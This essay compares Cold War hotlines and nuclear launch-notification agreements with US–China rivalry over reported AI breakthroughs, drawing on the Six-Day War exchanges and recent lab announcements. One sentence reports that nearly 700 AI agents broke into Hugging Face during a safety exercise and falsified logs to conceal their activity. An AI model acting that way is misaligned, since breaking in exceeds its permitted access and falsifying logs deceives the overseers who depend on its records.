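# Crisis hotlines and incident-prevention agreements as models for AI rivalry

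## Direct channels between rivals and the problem of a reported AI breakthrough

Rival states keep direct channels open so that an accident or a false alarm does not start a war. The best known is the Moscow–Washington hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis showed both governments that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow for a nuclear standoff. Diplomats call such arrangements confidence-building measures, steps that reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their arms. In September 2026 the US president, Donald Trump, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to add a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

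States have mostly relied on four instruments. A hotline is a standing direct link between the leaders or militaries of two states for talking quickly in a crisis. A notification channel is a staffed link that carries messages in agreed formats about listed events, such as a nuclear accident or a planned missile launch, so the other side does not have to guess what its radar has picked up. An incident-prevention agreement sets rules of conduct for encounters between rival forces, with regular meetings to review breaches, and is meant to keep a near-collision between two warships from turning into a battle. A declaratory statement is a public statement of policy in which a government tells others where it intends to draw a line. It includes no means of checking or enforcing that policy.

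All four have come up in discussions of AI. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), Christian Ruhl proposed a link modelled on the 1963 hotline and an agreement on AI incidents modelled on a 1971 US–Soviet agreement about nuclear accidents. He also pointed to a US government commission that wanted a version of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement for autonomous systems. The newest declaratory statement dates from 19 November 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

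Most of these proposals are meant for incidents, which usually leave some trace that both sides can examine. A reported breakthrough is a claim, leak or intelligence estimate, true or false, that a rival has made a large advance in AI, and it may leave no trace to examine. Whether Cold War hotlines and incident-prevention agreements could calm a government that has just received such a report depends first on why the report would frighten it.

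### Why a lead in AI might look decisive

These advances come from frontier developers, also called laboratories, which are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Two of them are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both are working towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress may accelerate.

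Writers disagree about how much AI must do before its work counts as recursive self-improvement. The definition in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* requires a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention, while Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, allows for a little human help. The difference matters because a company can truthfully say both that AI does much of its research and that it has not reached recursive self-improvement, and a foreign intelligence service may give weight to only one of the two statements.

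In most technologies a follower can hope to close the gap, partly because copying is cheaper than inventing. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, described the AI race in roughly those terms in remarks reported by VOA, the US-funded broadcaster: the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Recursive self-improvement would make catching up harder. Suppose one country's developers are six months ahead of another's. If both advance at the same speed, the gap stays at six months. If AI systems then double the leader's speed, the leader makes two years' worth of progress in the next year while the follower makes one, and the gap grows to eighteen months. If the leader's speed doubles again the year after, the gap reaches four and a half years.

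A government that accepts this picture has to ask what the leader could do with its head start. The leader might find flaws in the follower's software faster than the follower could repair them, or develop weapons the follower could not counter. The follower might then never be able to catch up, which is what some people mean when they say a lead could be decisive.

The picture depends on the speed-up continuing, which is uncertain. As AI takes over some research tasks, the tasks it does badly hold up the rest, and computing power may become the tighter limit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives both as reasons for caution about the company's own figures. A lead in the laboratory also does not immediately bring a military advantage, and a rival with nuclear weapons would still have them. But CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University,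 concludes that it may be difficult either to detect an extreme "intelligence explosion" or to rule one out in advance. A rival government that cannot rule one out could be frightened even if it is not convinced that one will happen.

### What a reported breakthrough looks like

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

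eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A hurried reader could take it to mean that OpenAI had quadrupled its research staff. OpenAI also cautioned that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and that people still set the research priorities.

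Eleven days later Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the term using a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Work counts as AI-led at AL4, where the system completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic found no work at AL5. A minister would probably hear about the jump from under 1% to 26% in half a year without hearing how "leads" was defined.

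In both announcements, companies were reporting on themselves. On 5 November METR, an independent organisation that measures AI capabilities, published the results of eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express, METR's main estimate was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and reported that humans remained in control of the research.

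In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from this that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He allowed that the estimates could be wrong and that obstacles could appear. Still, a specialist with no rival state to fear had interpreted a measured doubling of speed as a possible point of no return.

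### From report to panic

The same chain of inference would be more dangerous inside a rival government. It begins with a claim, which may be a company announcement, a resignation letter, a redacted study or an intercepted message. The leader will probably hear a one-line version.

The government's analysts then assess whether the claim is true. Anthropic's case shows how much honest estimates could differ. An analyst who relied on benchmark scores would conclude that the company was moving about twice as fast as before. One who relied on METR's informal polls and interviews would learn that employees with access to the best internal model thought they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These figures measure different things, but someone summarizing them can easily confuse them, and an official who fears blame for missing a breakthrough has a reason to pass on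 the larger one.

Next comes the fear of permanent loss, which makes the probability matter less than one might expect. Let *p* be the probability that the report is true, *L* the loss that acting now would avert if it is true, and *C* the cost of acting, including the risk of an accident or a war. Acting looks worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

For an ordinary setback, *L* is modest, and the government can wait for better evidence. If officials believe that they would fall behind permanently, they may judge *L* to be a hundred times *C*, and then a report with only a 2% chance of being true is enough to justify acting. Waiting also seems harmful to them, because they expect the gap to widen every month.

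Finally, the government can drop its own limits, for example by cutting safety tests short or giving its armed forces a system that hasn't been fully checked. Or it can act against the other side by stealing the model, sabotaging the data centres or threatening force. Either response gives the other side an alarming report of its own, and the process repeats with the roles reversed.

No government is known to have taken this path over AI, but a link between holding a lead and being willing to accept limits is already visible. In September, according to The Straits Times, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. In July, in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, he had paired the case for controls with the need to stay ahead of China, which he described as having "virtually no controls". He believed at the time that the US was winning, and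 a leader who thought the race nearly lost seems unlikely to be more patient.

### How AI differs from missiles

Cold War governments also feared that the other side had secretly pulled ahead, but they had two advantages that governments facing an AI breakthrough would lack.

The missiles belonged to the state, so a leader who wanted to reassure the other side could ask his own officials what his country had. With AI, companies hold most of the information. CSET describes the evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly said that outside observers and policymakers struggle to judge the pace of research because most of it happens inside the laboratories.

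A company's unreleased models matter most here. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's public models alone could support the argument that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed, and the acceleration is clear only when its internal models are included. A president could therefore deny a breakthrough in good faith and be wrong. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Those rules might not cover a breakthrough, since it is not an incident.

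The other advantage was that analysts could count missile silos in satellite photographs. A satellite photograph of a data centre shows the building but not what the company is training inside it. Figures published by OpenAI illustrate the problem. On 7 August it restricted work on its newest model, Astra, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power used for other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the drop and left the total almost unchanged. An outside observer who tracked only total computing activity would have missed a major change of direction.

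METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so a rival who watched only the growth of computing power would have had no warning. Counting data centres gives a rough idea of what a country could attempt, but it cannot show whether a particular report is true.

### Three things a message might try to say

To keep a reported AI breakthrough from causing panic, a government has to send a message that its rival will believe. Three messages matter most: "this was an accident", "this act does not mean what you think", and "we do not have what you fear". The hotline, the notification agreements and each of the later cases have to be judged on all three, because a channel that works well for one may be useless for another.

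Ruhl imagines a US drone that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, after which the US military would want to tell its Chinese counterpart that the drone's actions are unintended. Such a message is harder to believe about AI than about a stray missile. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to conceal their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Investigators normally take a cover-up as a sign of intent. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* includes a remark by the researcher Christopher LaRoche that, if something similar happened between the two countries, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

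A sender who says "this act does not mean what you think" acted deliberately but denies the purpose the other side suspects. A notice of a missile test is the standard example. Ruhl suggests that the United States and China could likewise notify each other before major AI training runs and before deploying new military systems that use AI. The receiver can compare such a notice with what follows. If a test missile lands where the sender said it would, the next notice is more credible. The receiver can check less about a training run, because its result stays inside the company.

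A reported breakthrough calls for the message "We do not have what you fear." It is the only one of the three that bears directly on *p*, and it is also the hardest to support, because it concerns something absent. There may be no event to investigate and nothing to compare the message with later. A government that had made the breakthrough and wanted time to exploit it would send the same words, so the denial is cheap talk, a message that a liar could send as easily as an honest party. To back it up, the government would have to show the other side the inside of its laboratories. The companies have strong reasons to refuse, since the details that would prove how far a company has got may also show a competitor how to get there. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on, describing the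 redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Even an honest government might not know whether to deny a reported breakthrough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's reviewers had a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data, which an official in Beijing or Washington answering a telephone message would not have.

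## The Moscow–Washington hotline since 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union built the first hotline because their messages to each other arrived hours late, a simpler problem than checking each other's claims. In October 1962, while their forces stood on alert, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, negotiated the removal of Soviet nuclear missiles from Cuba largely by letter.

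### Slow messages in the Cuban missile crisis

On 26 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy, offering to withdraw his military specialists from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. A messenger brought the letter to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., and the embassy dated its translation 7 p.m., according to the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). Staff then had to encode the text, send it, decode it and carry it to the president. It reached the White House at 9:15 p.m. Eastern time, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, an online chronology. Washington was seven hours behind Moscow, so the letter had taken about eleven and a half hours, of which translation at the embassy accounts for little more than two.

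The Soviet embassy in Washington was no better off. Its staff sent telegrams through Western Union and later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on his way to the office.

Khrushchev avoided the delay by having Radio Moscow broadcast his messages. On 27 October, before Kennedy had answered the first message, it broadcast a second, which added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. The broadcast arrived at once, but the Turkish government heard it too, and leaders find it harder to drop demands they have made in public.

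American officials also could not always tell who was speaking for Moscow. During the crisis a KGB officer in Washington, Aleksandr Feklisov, discussed a possible settlement with John Scali, a reporter for ABC News, and Scali's account went to the White House. For decades most historians assumed that the Kremlin had used Feklisov to test an offer, but in 1989 he told a conference in Moscow that it had not.

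Steven Miller (2020), a security scholar at Harvard, concludes in a study of nuclear hotlines that poor communication made the Cuban missile crisis harder to manage and more likely to escalate. The economist Thomas Schelling had suggested a direct link between Moscow and Washington in 1958, but nothing came of it. Within eight months of the crisis, the two governments agreed to set one up. Miller calls the hotline the first exception to the stalemate in their arms control talks.

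### The 1963 memorandum and how the link worked

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum of understanding on the hotline in Geneva on 20 June 1963. The White House (1963) described it as a first step towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963; Federation of American Scientists copy) reserves the link for emergencies and makes each government responsible for the part on its own territory. Each government must keep the link working continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but the leader is not obliged to reply.

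The hotline's main circuit was a telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, according to the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the official US account (2021). If the cable failed, operators could switch to a radio circuit through Tangier.

Each leader wrote in his own language, and the receiving side translated the message, so it always had the original words to consult. The Soviet Union gave the United States four sets of Russian teleprinters, which print text sent over a wire, and the United States gave the Soviet Union four English sets.

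Neither government wanted to show the other its secret cipher machines, so they encrypted hotline messages with a method that revealed nothing about those machines. The sending machine combined each character of the message with a random character from a punched tape, and the receiving machine used an identical tape to undo the change. If the tape is truly random and nobody uses it twice, an eavesdropper cannot recover the message. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and had its embassy deliver a copy to the terminal in the other capital.

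The hotline opened on 30 August 1963. The Americans tested it with the typing-test sentence about a quick brown fox, and the Soviets replied with a poetic description of sunset over Moscow, according to the Crypto Museum, an online collection on cipher machine history. Operators have tested it every hour since, with the Americans sending on even hours and the Russians on odd ones.

The American terminal is in the Pentagon's command centre. Six teams of two work eight-hour shifts there, each under an officer who serves as presidential translator. When a real message arrives, the team locks the doors and reports directly to the president.

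The Republican Party criticized the agreement in its 1964 platform, complaining that Kennedy's administration had opened a line to a sworn enemy before opening one to a proven friend.

### Upgrades, and whether the link still runs

The cable was fragile, and in 1965 a farmer in Finland cut it with his plough. On 30 September 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits, the same day they signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (State Department, 1971), which deals with nuclear accidents. Under the *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union (Federation of American Scientists), they kept the old circuits running until the satellite circuits worked and both sides agreed to drop the old ones.

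The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1984 to add fax machines, which entered service in 1986, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. Fax was much faster than the teleprinter and let leaders send maps, charts and drawings, according to the official commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Soviet Union* (1984). A map can settle a dispute over the position of a ship or an army more easily than text can. The US Army finished a $4.7 million renovation in 1990 that included new 60-foot satellite dishes, and the hotline added email in 2008.

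By its fiftieth anniversary in 2013, the hotline could also carry telephone calls, and the White House told the Associated Press that video would come soon. In November 2024, more than three decades after the Soviet Union dissolved, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that the presidents still had a secure line that could carry video, but that they were not using it at the time.

### The Six-Day War

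For almost four years the line carried little besides tests and New Year greetings. Israel then attacked Egypt on 5 June 1967, and the war soon drew in Jordan and Syria. The Soviet Union backed the Arab states, the United States was friendly to Israel, and both superpowers had warships in the Mediterranean.

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first substantive message that morning. It reached Washington at 7:59 a.m., according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, part of the State Department's published record. Kosygin called for an end to the fighting and asked President Lyndon Johnson to use his influence on Israel. Johnson promised to do so in his reply, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, which went out at 8:57. By 10 June the two men had exchanged 20 messages.

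At the start, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara discovered that the line ended at the Pentagon and had it extended to the White House, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*. The Soviets would not begin the exchange until they knew that Johnson was at the machine. Johnson's operators asked their counterparts how to address the premier, and on their advice the message began "Comrade Kosygin", which left the Soviets wondering whether Johnson was making fun of them. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, who advised Johnson during the crisis, recalled these details in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

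The operators logged the time of each step, so we can measure how much faster the hotline was than the letters of 1962. The table lists seven of Kosygin's messages, with times (all in Washington time) from the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* and the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a collection of the declassified documents.

| Kosygin's message | Left Moscow | Arrived in Washington | Reached Johnson | Total |
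|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | 6:07 p.m. | 6:10 p.m. | 6:15 p.m. | 8 minutes |
| 7 June | 8:18 a.m. | 8:23 a.m. | 8:34 a.m. | 16 minutes |
| 8 June, first | 9:48 a.m. | 10:15 a.m. | 10:31 a.m. | 43 minutes |
| 8 June, second | 12:20 p.m. | 12:23 p.m. | 12:30 p.m. | 10 minutes |
| 10 June, first | 8:48 a.m. | 8:52 a.m. | 9:05 a.m. | 17 minutes |
| 10 June, second | 9:44 a.m. | 9:52 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | 21 minutes |
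| 10 June, third | 11:31 a.m. | 11:34 a.m. | 11:43 a.m. | 12 minutes |

Even the slowest message took about a sixteenth as long as Khrushchev's letter had. However, Johnson was working from quick translations, and on 8 June the official translation came two hours after the first version.

The line did not speed up communication inside each government. On 6 June Johnson proposed a cease-fire and a withdrawal of troops. Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer, and in the meantime his ambassador to the United Nations accepted a cease-fire without a withdrawal, which was worse for Moscow's allies. Thompson said the Americans would probably have accepted a cease-fire with a withdrawal, but they held the ambassador to the terms he had agreed to.

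On the same day, Johnson denied Egypt's claim that American carrier aircraft were taking part in the attacks. The Soviet press was also calling the United States a participant in aggression. Johnson complained to Kosygin, pointed out that the Soviets knew where the American carriers were, and asked him to tell Cairo the claim was false. Of all the messages in the 1967 exchange, this is the closest to an assurance that "we do not have what you fear". Kosygin did not have to take Johnson's word for it, because Soviet ships were following the fleet and could report what its aircraft did.

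### The attack on USS Liberty

On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. Israel said it had mistaken the ship's identity. At first the Americans did not know who was responsible. The commander of the Sixth Fleet, the US naval force in the Mediterranean, ordered eight armed attack aircraft to defend the ship, with fighters to protect them. On radar, the planes would have appeared to be heading for Egypt, which had accused the United States of joining the war against it.

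At 10:15 a.m. a State Department official telephoned the senior Soviet diplomat in Washington to say that the aircraft were going only to investigate. He called again at 11:00 to say that Israel had carried out the attack. Johnson sent a hotline message at 11:17, and it reached Moscow seven minutes later. He told Kosygin that investigation was the "sole purpose" of the flight and asked him to inform the "proper parties". Kosygin replied within the hour that he had passed the message to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

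Thompson considered this a very successful use of the hotline and said it had made a big impression on the Russians. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow wrote that day that preventing such misreadings was one of the reasons for the link. This remains the best-documented case of a leader using a hotline to explain an action that the other side might misread.

The documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's collection make the success look less clear-cut. The Soviet embassy had already received the same news by telephone an hour earlier. The hotline took it straight to Kosygin, the one man who could vouch for it to Nasser. But the message was out of date and incomplete. The fleet's commander had ordered all the aircraft back at 10:40, more than half an hour before the message left Washington. Johnson also did not mention that, until then, the pilots had permission to use force "including destruction"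 to protect the ship. If the aircraft had reached the Liberty and fired on someone, Kosygin would have had good reason to think that Johnson had lied.

### Threats on the same line

Two days later, on the morning of 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced in Syria, Kosygin wrote over the hotline that the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", including military ones, unless the fighting stopped within hours. He warned that this could bring the two powers into a clash and lead to a "grave catastrophe".

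Johnson's advisers wondered whether Moscow was testing them, and whether a polite answer would look like backing down. Johnson sent one anyway, telling Kosygin that Israel had promised to stop and that, according to the US embassy in Israel, the firing was over. Kosygin answered that this was untrue. He wrote that he had constant contact with Damascus and that the Israelis were advancing on the city. The Americans could not easily check because they had no direct contact with the Syrian government, so the head of the CIA was trying to reach friendly embassies in Damascus.

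While Johnson wrote in a calm tone, he also moved his ships. McNamara suggested turning the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, and the CIA director, Richard Helms, observed that Soviet submarines would report the change of course to Moscow at once. Harold Saunders recorded Helms's account the following year in *Memorandum for the Record*. Johnson told his ambassador to the United Nations in a recorded telephone call, *LBJ and Arthur Goldberg, 15 July 1967*, that he had used a soft voice with Kosygin but had moved the ships up close, "and they understood that".

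Tension eased when televised proceedings at the UN Security Council showed that Israel had accepted a cease-fire, which Kosygin could see without relying on Johnson's word. It is hard to say how much the hotline messages contributed, since the fighting was ending anyway, but they gave both men a way to avoid escalating while they found out what was happening.

### 1971, 1973, 1979 and after

Later uses are less well documented. During the war between India and Pakistan in December 1971, President Richard Nixon used the line to press the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to restrain India, which the Soviet Union supported. Faster channels existed by then, but leaders seem to have chosen the hotline partly because using it showed the other side that the matter was urgent.

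The official US account cites the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and October 1973 as proof of the hotline's value. In 1973, Nixon and Brezhnev used it to argue over Israeli breaches of a cease-fire. But Brezhnev sent the most alarming Soviet message of that war through the Soviet ambassador in Washington. He proposed that the two powers send troops to Egypt together and hinted that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone. The United States responded by raising the alert level of its forces around the world.

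After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to tell Brezhnev that the invasion threatened peace and would damage relations everywhere unless he reversed it. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. Carter thought the answer was false and said so on television, and the troops stayed for more than nine years. There was no misunderstanding for the hotline to clear up, because Carter knew what the Soviet army was doing and objected to it.

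Moscow also reportedly used the hotline in December 1984 to warn Washington that a stray missile appeared to be heading for Hamburg, before it crashed in Finland. This would be a clear example of a "this was an accident" message, but little historical evidence confirms it.

### Why the line carried text

For its first decades, the hotline could not carry voice, although films usually show it as a red telephone. Its designers ruled out speech because they worried that leaders would misunderstand each other in conversation. An interpreter might choose the wrong word under pressure, or a leader might lose his temper.

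Using text rather than voice helped in 1967. When Kosygin's threat arrived on 10 June, Thompson checked the Russian original to confirm that it contained the words "including military". On the telephone he would have had to rely on what an interpreter heard. Johnson could also discuss each reply with his advisers before sending it. On 6 June he met with six of them in the Situation Room for 45 minutes before approving a reply.

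Exchanging written messages did not guarantee that leaders would reflect before replying. On 10 June Kosygin's second message left Moscow only five minutes after Johnson's reply had left Washington. Text does not solve the problem of trust either, because although the receiver can give weight to each deliberately chosen word, a false denial is as easy to write as a true one. The Soviets' insistence that Johnson be at the machine also suggests a further weakness, that a printed page does not prove who wrote it. The hotline did guarantee that a message came from the other government's own terminal, whereas Scali could not be sure that Feklisov spoke for his government.

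### Do hotlines work?

Many officials and scholars think the hotline has been valuable. Former US defense secretary Caspar Weinberger called it invaluable in major crises, and Ronan Mainprize argues in *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic*, published in The National Interest, that it was an essential brake on worsening relations. France and Britain set up their own lines to Moscow within a few years of its creation.

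The hotline has received more praise than the evidence supports. The two governments have never published a list of the times they used it. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported more than 15 uses since 1963, and the Six-Day War is the only crisis for which all the messages are public. Historians therefore judge the hotline mostly by one war in which neither superpower wanted to fight.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, reviewed hotlines and found "high uncertainty" about whether they work. It sorted the 1967 messages by purpose and classed 85.7% as crisis management, 4.8% as threats and 9.5% as mixed or unclear. These percentages correspond to 18, 1 and 2 messages out of a total of 21, one more than the official count. Because they describe the messages' purpose, the figures cannot show whether the messages changed anyone's decision.

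The hotline's effect on the Cold War is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same war without it. Relations between the superpowers also improved at times for other reasons, and better relations could explain both why two governments set up a hotline and why they settled their crises. The spread of hotlines is weak evidence that they work, since governments may want one for prestige or as an easy way to look responsible.

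Times when the hotline went unused also count against it. In November 1983, a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed some Soviet officials, who feared it was cover for a real attack. There is no known hotline message about the exercise. Leaders will not think to reassure the other side unless they know it is frightened, and the Americans did not realise how worried the Soviets were. Even a leader who does call may get no answer, as US officials have found with Beijing.

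Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon propose that hotlines work by building trust. On their account, a leader who uses the line treats his rival as trustworthy in a crisis, and the rival tends to act that way. Founders Pledge objects that they offer little evidence for the underlying theory and appear to have picked cases in which the leaders cooperated. That is a serious weakness, because a study of only cooperative cases cannot show that the hotline caused the cooperation. The theory would also have to explain the exchange over Afghanistan, when Carter used the line and came away trusting Brezhnev less.

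Founders Pledge still thinks that hotlines could be worth a great deal, because a nuclear war that stayed limited would kill far fewer people than one that did not. Let *q* be the yearly chance of a nuclear war, *d* the amount by which a line that survived the first strikes would lower the chance of escalation, and *N* the number of extra deaths if the war escalated. The expected number of lives saved each year is

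*q* × *d* × *N*.

The Founders Pledge example uses *q* = 1%, *d* = 0.02 percentage points and *N* of about a billion, which gives roughly 2,000 lives saved a year. The value of *d* is an assumption, and Founders Pledge is not certain that it is positive, because leaders who doubt that they could talk during a war may be more reluctant to start one. Existing hotlines may also fail during a war, since their terminals are in capitals that would be among the first targets.

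Founders Pledge suggests getting better evidence by simulating a nuclear crisis, randomly giving some teams a working hotline and others a broken one, and comparing how often each group escalates. It knew of no one who had run such an experiment.

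## Accident and launch notifications between nuclear-armed states

Nobody in Washington used the hotline to explain the 1983 Able Archer exercise, because officials there didn't know how badly Moscow needed an explanation. Notifications avoid this problem because a duty officer sends one whenever a listed event happens, whether or not anyone thinks the other side is worried.

An officer can send these notifications without a minister's permission, and *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes them as "in essence preauthorized". The same kind of message goes out before every missile test, so it carries no political signal, whereas a leader who uses a hotline tells the other side that something is badly wrong. However, the system covers only the events its negotiators thought to list.

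### The 1971 agreement and its 1988 extension

In the early sessions of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), American and Soviet delegates found that both governments feared an accidental war. According to the State Department, they set up two working groups, one on the hotline and one on nuclear incidents. The second group's work became the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. It has no end date and is still in force. Its main articles are short:

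- Article 2 obliges each side to tell the other immediately about an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The side that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless or destroy it.
- Article 3 requires the same immediate notice if a side's missile warning system detects unidentified objects, or if something appears to be interfering with that system.
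- Article 4 requires advance notice of any planned missile launch that will go beyond the launching country's territory in the direction of the other.
- Article 5 covers other unexplained nuclear incidents. Each side must act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely, and each may volunteer information or ask for it.
- Article 6 makes the hotline the main channel for urgent messages and leaves the choice of channel open for the rest.

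Article 4 is the easiest to apply because it depends only on whether a planned launch will cross the border towards the other country. Articles 2 and 3 apply only when an event "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". The government that had the accident judges whether it could, so an official who wants to keep the accident quiet can convince himself that the risk was never serious.

Article 4 left out many tests because it did not cover missiles that landed on their owner's own range. At a summit in Moscow in 1988, the two governments agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, wherever it was going. Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009) includes the official explanation that earlier agreements had covered only some of these launches.

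### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

By 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union had centres to which they could send the notices. A working group led by two US senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had proposed centres in 1983 that would keep a 24-hour watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. The senators also wanted officials to use them to discuss nuclear doctrine and to stay in contact during an act of nuclear terrorism. President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in 1985 to start expert talks, and on 15 September 1987 their governments signed the agreement to create the centres.

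The result was narrower than the senators' plan. CIA reports from the negotiations show that the Soviet delegation insisted on restricting the centres to nuclear matters, although some American commentators suspected Reagan's officials of narrowing the plan to limit Congress's influence. According to the official commentary, in a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, the centres were not meant to manage crises, and their satellite links are separate from the hotline. The Federation's copy of *Protocol I to the Agreement* lists the notices the centres must carry, starting with the launches covered by Article 4 of the 1971 agreement.

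The US put its centre in the State Department, and the Soviet Union put its own in the Ministry of Defence. *NRRC Watch Center*, an official description of the US centre, mentions three eight-hour shifts a day, written procedures for every message, and a treaty requirement that a Russian-speaking officer always be on duty. Staff test the line every two hours.

The 1987 agreement also lets either side send extra messages as a gesture of goodwill. The US sent an extra message on 11 September 2001, when it raised the alert level of its forces after the terrorist attacks. The usual military link to Moscow was down because a hijacked plane had hit the Pentagon, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov treat this as a success for the centres. The message probably helped, though relations were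 good at the time, and President Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to call the White House to offer help.

### What still flows

The centres soon became busy. The American one exchanged 1,800 messages with its Soviet counterpart in its first year. Most of the later traffic between them came from New START, a 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons and required both sides to report changes in their forces. Gottemoeller and Zhukov obtained the yearly totals from the US centre's director:

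| Year | New START notices from Russia | New START notices to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 |
| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 |

Russia sent more New START notices in 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine, than in 2021. It stopped sending them after suspending the treaty in February 2023, and the United States kept sending its own until that June. Officials told Time that Russia's total would probably fall below 10% of its 2019 level. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that planners on both sides will now rely more on worst-case assumptions.

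The United States and Russia have continued to notify each other of missile launches. *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (Sokov, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that in November 2024 the United States told Russia about a Minuteman III test, and Russia told the United States before firing an Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile, a class the 1988 agreement does not cover, so Russia was apparently not required to give notice. CGTN (2025) reported that the United States gave notice of another Minuteman test a year later. In May 2026 Russia said it had given notice of a test of the Sarmat, its newest intercontinental missile. TASS's *Russia notified US, other countries of Sarmat tests* reports that the Russian centre "operates in automatic mode", which is roughly what its designers wanted.

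Launch notices outlasted New START data exchanges because they protect the country that sends them, which would suffer first if the other side mistook its test for an attack. New START data mainly helped the other side's planners, so Russia could withhold it to put pressure on Washington over Ukraine. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, found a similar pattern across several countries: modest, clearly defined launch agreements have lasted, while broad and intrusive schemes have often failed. One failure was a planned joint centre where Americans and Russians would have shared launch data.

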